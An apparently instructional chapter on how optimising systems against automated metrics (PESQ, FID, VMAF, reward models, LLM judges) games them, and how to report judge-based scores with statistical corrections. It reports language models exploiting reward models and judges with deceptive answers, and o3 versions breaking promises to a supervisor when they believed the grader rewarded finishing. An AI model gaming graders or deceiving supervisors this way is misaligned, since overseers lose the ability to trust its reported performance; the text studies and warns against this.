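De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same kind of network in different ways on a public collection of noisy speech. They trained one version to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean recording, and another only to raise PESQ. The table also shows POLQA, PESQ's successor, and the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong.

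| Recordings | PESQ | POLQA | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, unprocessed | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.3% |
| Network trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 7.6% |
| Network trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | 8.5% |

Ten audio experts rated the output of a network trained to raise PESQ below the unprocessed noisy recordings, even though its PESQ of 3.82 would have looked like the state of the art. They rated ten recordings in each version without knowing which version was which. The network had added high-pitched sounds to the speech. The words were still about as easy to recognise as before, so an intelligibility test alone would have missed the damage.

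The researchers also trained a network to raise PESQ while distorting the sound as much as possible. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then added the click without a network, by replacing only the first sample of each noisy recording with the number 666. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

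The trick works because of the level alignment. PESQ estimates a recording's level by adding up the squares of its samples, and one huge value can dominate that sum. In a three-second clip with 48,000 samples of typical size 0.1, the squares add up to 480. A single sample of 666 adds 443,556, more than 900 times as much. PESQ therefore gets the level badly wrong and severely underestimates the disturbance. PESQ misses the click itself because the next stage cuts the recording into short slices and fades each one in from zero, which multiplies the first sample by zero.

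This flaw is easy to repair. De Oliveira and colleagues based the level on the 85th percentile of the squared samples instead of their sum. The click then had almost no effect on the scores, which still had a correlation of 0.973 with ordinary PESQ. But the network trained on PESQ alone exploited a different weakness, which this repair doesn't fix.

In a last experiment, they adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings directly, without a network, to raise the score from the copy of PESQ. They kept the first and last few hundred samples fixed to prevent clicks. The copy's score rose from 1.89 to 4.40 and real PESQ from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. For some recordings, real PESQ eventually began to fall while the copy's score was still improving, so the procedure was also exploiting small differences between the copy and real PESQ.

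Training systems on PESQ can also make PESQ less reliable for comparing them. Torcoli and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.73 between PESQ and listeners' ratings in two ordinary tests of speech enhancement. In a third test, which included a system optimised on PESQ, the correlation was only 0.28. The tests differed in other ways too, but that system's high PESQ scores did not correspond to better sound.

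### PESQ as one training goal among several

Hardly anyone trains a network on PESQ alone. Developers usually combine it with other goals that keep the output close to the clean recording, which should prevent the worst ways of gaming the score. In 2026, de Oliveira and colleagues tested this practice with three versions of a diffusion model for speech. One was trained without PESQ, one with a small weight on it, and one with twice that weight.

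| | No PESQ | Small weight | Double weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| COVL (a composite metric) | 3.53 | 4.21 | 4.33 |
| POLQA | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
| SI-SDR (higher means less distortion) | 19.4 dB | 13.2 dB | 7.7 dB |
| Strength in the listening test | 0.534 | 0.371 | 0.095 |

The metrics in the table come from recordings similar to the training material, while the listening test also included a harder, unfamiliar collection. The chance that a listener prefers one version to another is its strength in the last row divided by the sum of the two versions' strengths. The twelve expert listeners would therefore choose the model trained without PESQ over the double-weight version about 85% of the time, and over the small-weight version about 59% of the time. On familiar recordings, the model trained without PESQ and the small-weight version were close, so a little PESQ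 did little harm there. But the large rise in the score brought no benefit that listeners could hear.

A second system, SEMamba, was trained to raise its PESQ score as predicted by a neural network, which learned to make that prediction during training. Adding this goal raised PESQ only from 3.35 to 3.42 on familiar recordings and lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on unfamiliar ones. Listeners again preferred the version trained without it, by a margin that chance would produce about 3% of the time.

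COVL is calculated partly from PESQ, so it was weaker evidence that training on PESQ had helped than it seemed. It is one of three composite metrics that many researchers report beside PESQ. Each is a weighted sum of simpler measures, including PESQ, with the weights fitted to listeners' ratings. De Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounted for 91% of the variance in COVL, 69% in the second composite and 59% in the third. A paper that reports improvements in all four metrics could therefore have little more than one piece of evidence.

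The distortion measure SI-SDR was useful as a warning, since the double-weight version scored below the unprocessed noisy recordings, at 8.4 dB. POLQA was less helpful, because the small-weight version got the best score, including on unfamiliar recordings, where listeners more clearly preferred the model without PESQ. POLQA is newer than PESQ but takes a similar approach, so it may share some of its weaknesses.

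### When training on the metric helps

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) had much better results from training image generators on Fréchet distance. FID needs tens of thousands of pictures to give a stable score, but one training step handles about a thousand. They therefore kept running averages of the means and covariances over many steps, and adjusted the generator using only the newest pictures. Using each batch alone worsened FID from 3.31 to 3.84. With the running averages, FID fell to 0.81.

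The pictures also improved. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes between grids of nine pictures, and they preferred the retrained generators to the originals in all three families tested. But these generators had been trained on features from three networks together, only one of which was Inception-v3, the network behind FID. The evidence that training on FID alone helped is weaker, because it comes from the researchers' own judgment of the pictures and from other automated distances.

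FID was a poor guide to which version was best. The last column below shows the Fréchet distance computed with features from CLIP, which none of these versions had trained on. Each value is a multiple of the distance for real photographs that were not in the reference set.

| Features used in training | FID | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.1 |
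| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.8 |
| Real photographs, for comparison | 1.68 | 1.0 |

Anyone judging by FID would have rejected the version trained on SigLIP2 features, although its objects were better formed and its CLIP distance was less than half the original's. Several generators had a lower FID than the real photographs, which scored 1.68, and the best reached 0.72. Yet voters preferred the real photographs to every generator's images. A lower FID can't be good evidence of more realistic pictures once generators score better than real photographs.

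FID can also be gamed. Yang and colleagues trained a generator to improve both FID and another Inception-based score, deliberately using steps 100 times larger than usual. Its FID was 2.09, better than the original's 3.31, but the pictures had obvious faults and unnatural colours. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 just by adding the same visible noise pattern to every picture. They also found that longer training on FID could do harm. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, one generator's Inception distance improved by 29.4% while its CLIP distance got 8.5% worse.

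To fix this, they add another feature network and keep retraining it to find differences between the generated and real pictures, so the generator can't exploit a fixed blind spot. On one large generator, the average distance measured with three networks kept out of training was 41% lower than with Yang's method.

### Why the two metrics behaved differently

Much of the difference probably comes from how much the outputs could still improve. Yang's generators had to produce a whole picture in a single step, and many of their pictures had visible faults, so reducing the Fréchet distance often meant fixing those faults. The speech networks already had the clean recording as a target, and training on squared error alone gave good results. That left less for training on PESQ to improve, so a larger share of any further rise in the score could come from the metric's flaws.

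The strength of the training also matters. The network that ended up below the noise was trained only to raise PESQ, whereas Yang's generators already worked and changed slowly. Fréchet training also failed when the steps were 100 times larger. But gentle training can't be the whole explanation, because the 2026 study gave PESQ only a small weight and still found no improvement that listeners preferred.

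FID may also be harder to fool with a single trick because it compares 2,048 averages and about two million covariances, calculated over thousands of pictures. PESQ scores each recording separately, and one sample was enough to throw off its score. The noise pattern shows that even FID's many measurements miss some flaws. Nobody has run an experiment that separates these explanations. The human evidence is not quite comparable because listeners heard the effect of adding PESQ itself, while viewers never judged the results of training with FID alone.

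### Enhancing a video to raise VMAF

VMAF is Netflix's full-reference metric for compressed video. It combines several simpler measures in a model fitted to viewers' ratings, and scores each video from 0 to 100. Ordinary image editing can raise VMAF without training a network. Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues, in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, raised it by changing colours and contrast, while SSIM barely fell. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) reports increases of up to 63% from a stronger contrast adjustment. Viewers mostly found the edited videos looked the same or worse.

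This is a problem for engineers who use VMAF to compare compression programs, because a program can win by boosting the contrast before compressing the video. Google added an optional setting to its AV1 video encoder that processes video to raise VMAF. Netflix responded with a version called NEG, for "no enhancement gain". Compression normally removes detail, so if a copy shows stronger detail than the original, something other than compression probably added it. NEG limits the credit for such gains. The method in the 2021 study still raised the NEG score by up to 23.6%, but by only 5.9% on average.

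In June 2026, Netflix published a revised metric, introduced in *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026). According to thenote.app's summary, also titled *VMAF v1*, NEG is now on by default, and the metric also covers colour faults and banding, the visible steps that compression can leave in a smooth sky. NEG doesn't make the score safe to train on, though. *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG* (2026) proposes an extra safeguard for engineers who train neural compression programs on it.

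Whether sharpening is a fault depends on the goal. A viewer may like a sharper picture, but a studio may want its film to keep its original look, and a comparison of compression programs should measure only compression. Engineers need to choose the goal before they can say whether a higher score is an error.

Other image metrics have similar weaknesses. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics* (2022) describes networks that process an image to raise its score on one of four metrics. The networks raised the scores of JPEG images by up to 23–98%, depending on the metric, but for most of the metrics the images looked no better or got worse.

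### What happens with language models

Developers often train language models to raise an automated score. They show people pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimized for a reward model's score before its answers get worse. Measuring this directly would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model for the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

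At first, both scores rose. Later, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. This happened with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, and with a simpler method called best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score $R$ followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

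Here $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constant $\alpha$ controls the early rise and $\beta$ the later fall. For best-of-$n$, $d^2=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the formula gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
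| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000. The formula still fit, which is much stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the reward model's score equals the gold score plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9. Then 81% (0.9²) of any rise in the reward model's score reflects a rise in the gold score, so the gold score should keep rising, only more slowly. A different kind of error must cause the fall. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Training a system to raise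 that score then produces answers much longer than any in the data, and at those lengths adding more no longer helps.

Larger reward models and more training data made the fall less severe. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers did no better than stopping early, although this result may depend on the training settings. The study's main weakness is that the gold model came from the same family as the small reward models and may have shared some of their mistakes. The study also can't show what happens when human raters themselves prefer an answer that only looks good.

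Two later studies extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula, and this version explained 97–99% of the variation in its experiments. Both studies still used a language model in place of human raters.

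LLM judges can fail in the same way when developers use them as rewards. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that judges of mathematics with no special training are easy to exploit. More capable judges may only make the failure harder to see. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that answer directly with judges that reason first, using the larger model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. Models trained with the direct judges soon learned to exploit them. Models trained with the reasoning judges received high scores from the gold standard too, but they had learned to write deceptive answers that also fooled other LLM judges on a popular benchmark, so checking with a second LLM judge would not have exposed the problem.

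### Models that learn what their grader wants

Training strengthened whatever raised the speech network's PESQ score, which didn't require the network to represent what PESQ was. A capable language model can also learn that a grader exists, work out what the grader probably rewards, and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that tries to score well behaves identically to one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

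To separate the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and the leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but they could finish their coding task only by breaking that promise.

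They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both saved during a long reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise at about the 87% rate in the table, so the striking effect was that it became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

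Experiments with harmless choices support the same explanation. In the documents, the grader and another authority had opposite preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference over that of users or leadership more often, while choices between users and leadership changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The results suggest that more training on graders can make a model's good behaviour depend on what it thinks the grader wants. The percentages don't show how often a released model would break a promise, because these were intermediate versions of o3 with artificial beliefs.

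### Keeping an evaluator and some ratings out of training

Before training begins, developers should choose a second evaluator and keep it out of both the training goal and model selection. Selection is easy to overlook. Someone who saves 200 versions of a network and keeps the one with the highest PESQ is doing best-of-$n$ with $n=200$, even if PESQ wasn't used in training. Checking the second evaluator's score after every change has the same effect.

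The second evaluator needs different weaknesses from the first. COVL didn't meet this requirement because it consisted mostly of PESQ. POLQA exposed the problem with the network trained only on PESQ, but not the milder problem two years later. CLIP features were useful for evaluating generators that had trained on other networks. Independence is harder to establish for LLM judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that its gold judge belonged to the same model family as the judges it was checking, and that a small check with another model from that family was inconclusive. A model that can predict what a held-back grader rewards may also raise its score from that grader.

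Developers therefore also need fresh human ratings of the trained system's outputs, because people gave the old ratings before the clicks or the strange colours existed. They should compare these outputs with those of the system before it was trained to raise the score and, where possible, those of a version trained without the metric, as in the 2026 speech study. Otherwise an improvement from longer training or better data can look like a benefit of the metric.

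Quality can peak partway through training, so it helps to collect ratings at several points. If PESQ rises from 3.0 to 3.4 to 3.7 while the share of listeners who prefer the new system to the old one goes from 60% to 65% to 50%, the middle version is the best one to keep. The 65% slightly overstates how much listeners prefer it, because the team chose the version with the highest share, so a fair final figure requires new listeners or new recordings.

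Fresh ratings can also improve the evaluator. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals raises the final gold score in reinforcement learning by $\beta d\log k$, or about $1.4\beta d$ for four rounds, assuming that each round behaves like the first. But developers have to set aside some ratings in every round as an independent test.

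## Reporting scores from an imperfect evaluator

Two scores with the same name can come from different calculations. Before comparing a new system's PESQ or FID with a rival's, engineers need to know which version of the metric each team used and how each team prepared its files. They also have to allow for the evaluator's errors, which they can estimate from a small sample of human labels.

### Four versions of PESQ

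The original PESQ of 2001 gives a raw score for narrowband speech, which covers roughly the 300 to 3,100 Hz that a traditional telephone carries. In 2003 the ITU added a formula that converts the raw score to the MOS scale. The wideband version of 2005 covers 50 to 7,000 Hz and uses different filters and a different conversion. In 2018 the ITU corrected the wideband version's filter settings, which created a fourth version.

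Torcoli and colleagues ran several of these PESQ versions on the same recordings. The raw narrowband and wideband scores typically differed by 0.58 points (RMSE) and by as much as 1.86. Correcting the wideband filters typically changed the score by 0.52 points and by as much as 1.30. Differences between rival systems can be far smaller. For example, training on PESQ raised SEMamba's score on familiar recordings by 0.07 points.

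The ITU published the 2018 correction as text and left users to change the code themselves. None of the open programs included it until Torcoli and colleagues released one that did, so a paper that reports "wideband PESQ" most likely gives uncorrected scores. The correction hardly affects PESQ's correlation with listeners' ratings, but it matters when comparing scores across papers.

Programs that implement the same version of the metric mostly agree. A popular Python package that runs the ITU's own code reproduced the ITU's scores almost exactly, with an RMSE of 0.03. A PyTorch rewrite had an RMSE of 0.14, and its scores for some recordings were much further off. Another Python package calculates only the raw narrowband score, so a researcher who installs it by mistake gets a different metric under the same name.

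PESQ is meant for single-channel sound, but the ITU's program also accepts stereo files. It alternates samples from the left and right channels and treats the result as one long recording. The scores still look plausible, so they would not alert the user. Torcoli and colleagues advise authors to name the version and the program and explain how they handled stereo.

### How file handling and sample size change FID

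Inception-v3, the network FID uses, was built for images 299 pixels wide, so an FID program has to shrink larger ones first. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 0 and 200. Averaging each pair gives an even grey of 100, which is how fine stripes look from a distance. Keeping only every second pixel gives 0 throughout, which is solid black.

A good resizing program averages over a wider area the more it shrinks a picture. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that the usual FID programs for PyTorch and TensorFlow used an area of fixed size instead. Hair and glasses came out noisy and jagged when these programs shrank photographs of faces. The two programs also resized pictures differently, so the same pictures could get two different FIDs.

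File formats also affect FID. JPEG compression changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that affect Inception-v3's output. When the training photographs were JPEGs, saving the generated pictures as JPEGs too improved one generator's FID from 4.00 to 3.48, with no change to the generator. Parmar and colleagues released Clean-FID, a program that standardises these steps.

The number of generated pictures also affects the score. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that FID is too high on average when it comes from a limited sample. Take a perfect generator and a single feature with a standard deviation of 2. The average over $N$ generated pictures will land slightly above or below the true mean. FID squares that miss, so misses in opposite directions can't cancel, and the expected penalty is $4/N$. The full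 metric accumulates errors like this over 2,048 averages and all their covariances. The result is approximately

$$\text{average FID from } N \text{ pictures}=\text{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{N}$$

where $\text{FID}_\infty$ is the score an unlimited number of pictures would give.

The constant $K$ differs between generators, so using the same number of pictures $N$ for each one doesn't make the comparison fair. Chong and Forsyth trained two generators with the same design, and which one had the better FID depended on $N$.

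To remedy this, they calculate FID for several sample sizes, plot the scores against $1/N$, and extend the straight line to $1/N = 0$. In the invented example below, generator A's FID falls by 1.6 as $1/N$ falls by 0.00008, a slope of 20,000. Extending the line from 50,000 pictures to an unlimited number removes another 0.4 (20,000 × 0.00002).

| Generated pictures | $1/N$ | Generator A | Generator B |
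|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| 50,000 | 0.00002 | 10.4 | 10.64 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

Repeating the calculation would not reveal this bias, because the scores vary little between runs. In 50 repeated runs with 50,000 pictures each, the FIDs of five generators had standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.06. Chong and Forsyth conclude that no comparison at a fixed sample size is reliable. That seems too strong for generators whose scores are 20 points apart, but it is fair for generators with similar scores. Extrapolation does not correct the features, which caused FID's larger disagreements with human judgments.

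### Settings for an LLM judge

An LLM judge has more settings than either metric, and a report has to state all of them.

| Setting | What to state | How much it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and whether it reasons before answering | GPT-4o agreed with 67% of JudgeBench's labels, GPT-5.4 with 81% |
| Prompt | Full text, including definitions and the scale | With the strictest prompt about citations, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer in only 2% of comparisons |
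| Temperature | Value, and the number of runs | Judges repeated their verdict over 95% of the time at 0, but as little as 70% at 1 |
| Order of answers | Whether the judge saw both orders, and what happened when its verdicts conflicted | GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs |
| Ties | Whether the judge could return one, and whether tied pairs counted | GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench was 66% with ties and 85% without |

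The figures for model and order come from Norman and colleagues, who cite earlier studies for the temperature figures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to 0 makes a judge more repeatable, but not perfectly so. At that setting, 16 judges averaged a test-retest reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

The effect of answer order also depends on the material being judged. When the answers were swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, so a team can't assume its own judge will follow the general pattern. Naming only the model family isn't enough, because Gemini 2.5 Flash showed position bias and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost none of it.

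PESQ still runs years after the ITU withdrew it, because anyone can keep a copy of the code. When a company withdraws a hosted language model, outsiders can no longer run it. Norman and colleagues warn that companies also change hosted models without notice. Rerunning a fixed set of items every month would expose many of these changes, and using a judge with downloadable weights avoids both problems.

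A team that uses a hosted judge should save its prompts, the answers it scored, the judge's raw verdicts and the human labels. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the team can then run a replacement judge on the same labelled answers and measure its error rates without paying for new labels. The team will also have to rescore the older systems, since their scores came from a different judge.

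### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Fixed settings make a score easier to repeat, but the judge still makes mistakes. Suppose it marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true share of good answers is $\theta$, the judge passes $\theta q_1$ of all answers correctly and $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ by mistake. Its observed pass rate $p$ is therefore

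$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)=\theta(q_1+q_0-1)+1-q_0$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, an observed pass rate of 0.80 implies a true rate of 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. Of 1,000 answers, about 857 are good, and the judge passes 771 of them. It also passes 29 of the 143 bad ones, for a total of 800 passes, which matches the observed rate.

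This judge's raw pass rate is too low when more than two-thirds of the answers are good, and too high when fewer are. It also shrinks differences between systems, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and showed how to calculate the uncertainty. The two error rates are themselves estimates, so they add to the variance of the result:

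$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has scored, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the labelled sample.

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 answers and passes 800. People label another 210 answers, drawn at random from the same source. They pass 180, of which the judge passes 162, so its sensitivity is 0.90. They fail 30, of which the judge fails 24, so its specificity is 0.80. If these two rates were known exactly, the 95% margin on the corrected pass rate would be ±0.035. Because they are estimated from only 210 answers, the margin doubles to ±0.071, and the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.93. Having the judge score a million more answers would reduce the margin only to ±0.061.

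The uncorrected rate of 0.80 has a much smaller margin of ±0.025, but its interval doesn't contain 0.86. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the bias was close to zero. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

Dividing by $q_1+q_0-1$ magnifies errors in the numerator when the judge is weak. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.55, the divisor is 0.2, so these errors grow fivefold.

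The 210 human labels alone give a more precise estimate than the corrected judge does. Their estimate is 0.857 with a margin of ±0.047, compared with ±0.071 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues found the same with real data. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and none of the corrected judges would have been more precise than the human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help, so whether a judge improves the estimate depends on the task as well as the judge.

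### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, skips the error rates. It takes the judge's average over the unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\text{judge's average}+\text{average of (human}-\text{judge)}$$

In the example, people passed 180 of the 210 labelled answers and the judge passed 168 (162 good ones and 6 bad ones). The average difference is 12/210, or 0.057. Adding it to the judge's 0.80 gives 0.857.

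PPI also works for scores on a scale. If a MOS predictor's scores average 3.9 on 5,000 recordings, and listeners rate a random 100 of them an average of 0.2 points lower than the predictor does, the estimated mean listener rating for all 5,000 is 3.7.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}}=\text{human average}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's average on unlabelled answers}-\text{judge's average on labelled answers})$$

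Statisticians choose $\lambda$ to make the variance as small as possible. For a useless judge, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.44.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 0.80 | ±0.025 |
| Error-rate correction | 0.857 | ±0.071 |
| PPI | 0.857 | ±0.051 |
| 210 human labels alone | 0.857 | ±0.047 |
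| PPI++ | 0.857 | ±0.039 |

Only PPI++ improves on the human labels, and it is about as precise as 304 labels would be without a judge.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI is always at least as precise as the error-rate correction in large samples. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes as labels, which gave 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the error-rate correction, which is most of the possible range, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++.

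That is a large improvement over the correction, but a standard interval from the same 41 to 49 labels alone would be only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing here. This isn't surprising, because some did little better than chance. With Qwen3-235B as Claude's opponent, GPT-5.2 had an estimated sensitivity of 0.64 and specificity of 0.50.

### When the labelled sample differs from the data

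The two methods fail in different ways when the labelled answers don't resemble the ones being scored. Suppose the team keeps its 210 labels and moves on to harder questions, on which only half of the answers are good. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it passes 55% of the answers (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20). The error-rate correction gives (0.55 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.50, which is the true share. PPI still adds the old difference of 0.057 and gives 0.607.

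Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason, since teams often collect labels once and reuse them for later data. But harder questions may also make the judge worse, and then its old error rates no longer apply. The safest approach is to label a random sample of the same outputs the judge is scoring. When failures are rare, though, that sample may contain too few bad answers to estimate the specificity reliably.

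Another way to handle uneven performance, described in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), is to build the judge's error rates into the estimate. These rates can vary between kinds of output.

### When the judge errs more on one system

Many teams want to know which of two systems is better, and it is tempting to measure the judge's error rates once and use them for both. The specificity terms then cancel, and the corrected difference is simply

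$$\hat\theta_A-\hat\theta_B=\frac{p_A-p_B}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

For any judge better than chance, the denominator is positive and less than 1. Correcting every system's score with the same error rates therefore widens the gaps between systems but never changes their order. If the judge has the order wrong, the correction makes the mistake look bigger.

In the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, Fiedler found that Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where a sum of 1 is no better than chance.

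| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38, the value for Qwen, gives roughly the −33.0 in the second row. PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma clearly ahead, but it exaggerated the lead so much that its interval missed the true value. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled answers, which may have favoured Gemma by chance.

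On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the difference in the judge's error rates for them could have been due to chance. But the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Checking that the error rates are similar is therefore necessary but not sufficient, especially when two systems are close.

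A high agreement rate doesn't prevent these errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can overstate one model's pass rate by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Without further information, the judge can only be trusted to rank models that are more than 20 points apart.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals, along with the number of labels and whether the systems shared them. The report should also state which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. If the judge is weak or uneven, the team should make a weaker claim rather than pick the method that gives the most favourable answer.

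### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any unbiased correction can achieve. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, the judge can make each human label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many answers it scores. In the running example $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so the limit is 1.6. With unlimited scoring by the judge, 210 labels would be as good as 336.

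They then showed that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge is no better than the model it is scoring, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. By "no better" they mean that the judge agrees with human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives a good answer. The proof also assumes that scores are pass-or-fail and that the answers people label are chosen at random.

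An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions well, and a judge agrees with people on 90 of its verdicts. A judge that passed every answer would reach that figure, but its verdicts would carry no information. A judge that failed all ten bad answers and ten good ones would also reach it. The second judge is much better, but half of its failing marks are wrong. Its $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so each human label used with it is worth at most 1.8 labels used without it.

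In practice the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, an earlier multiple-choice benchmark, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped a little, but the factor stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model. Dorner and colleagues report that a 2018 study using essentially the same method with older text metrics saved only about 10%.

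The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, each human label can be worth up to eight labels used without a judge. This could happen when the judge has a reference solution or can run code to check an answer. A better method for choosing which answers to label might also help, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests with leading models, it rarely more than doubled the value of each label compared with similar sampling without a judge.

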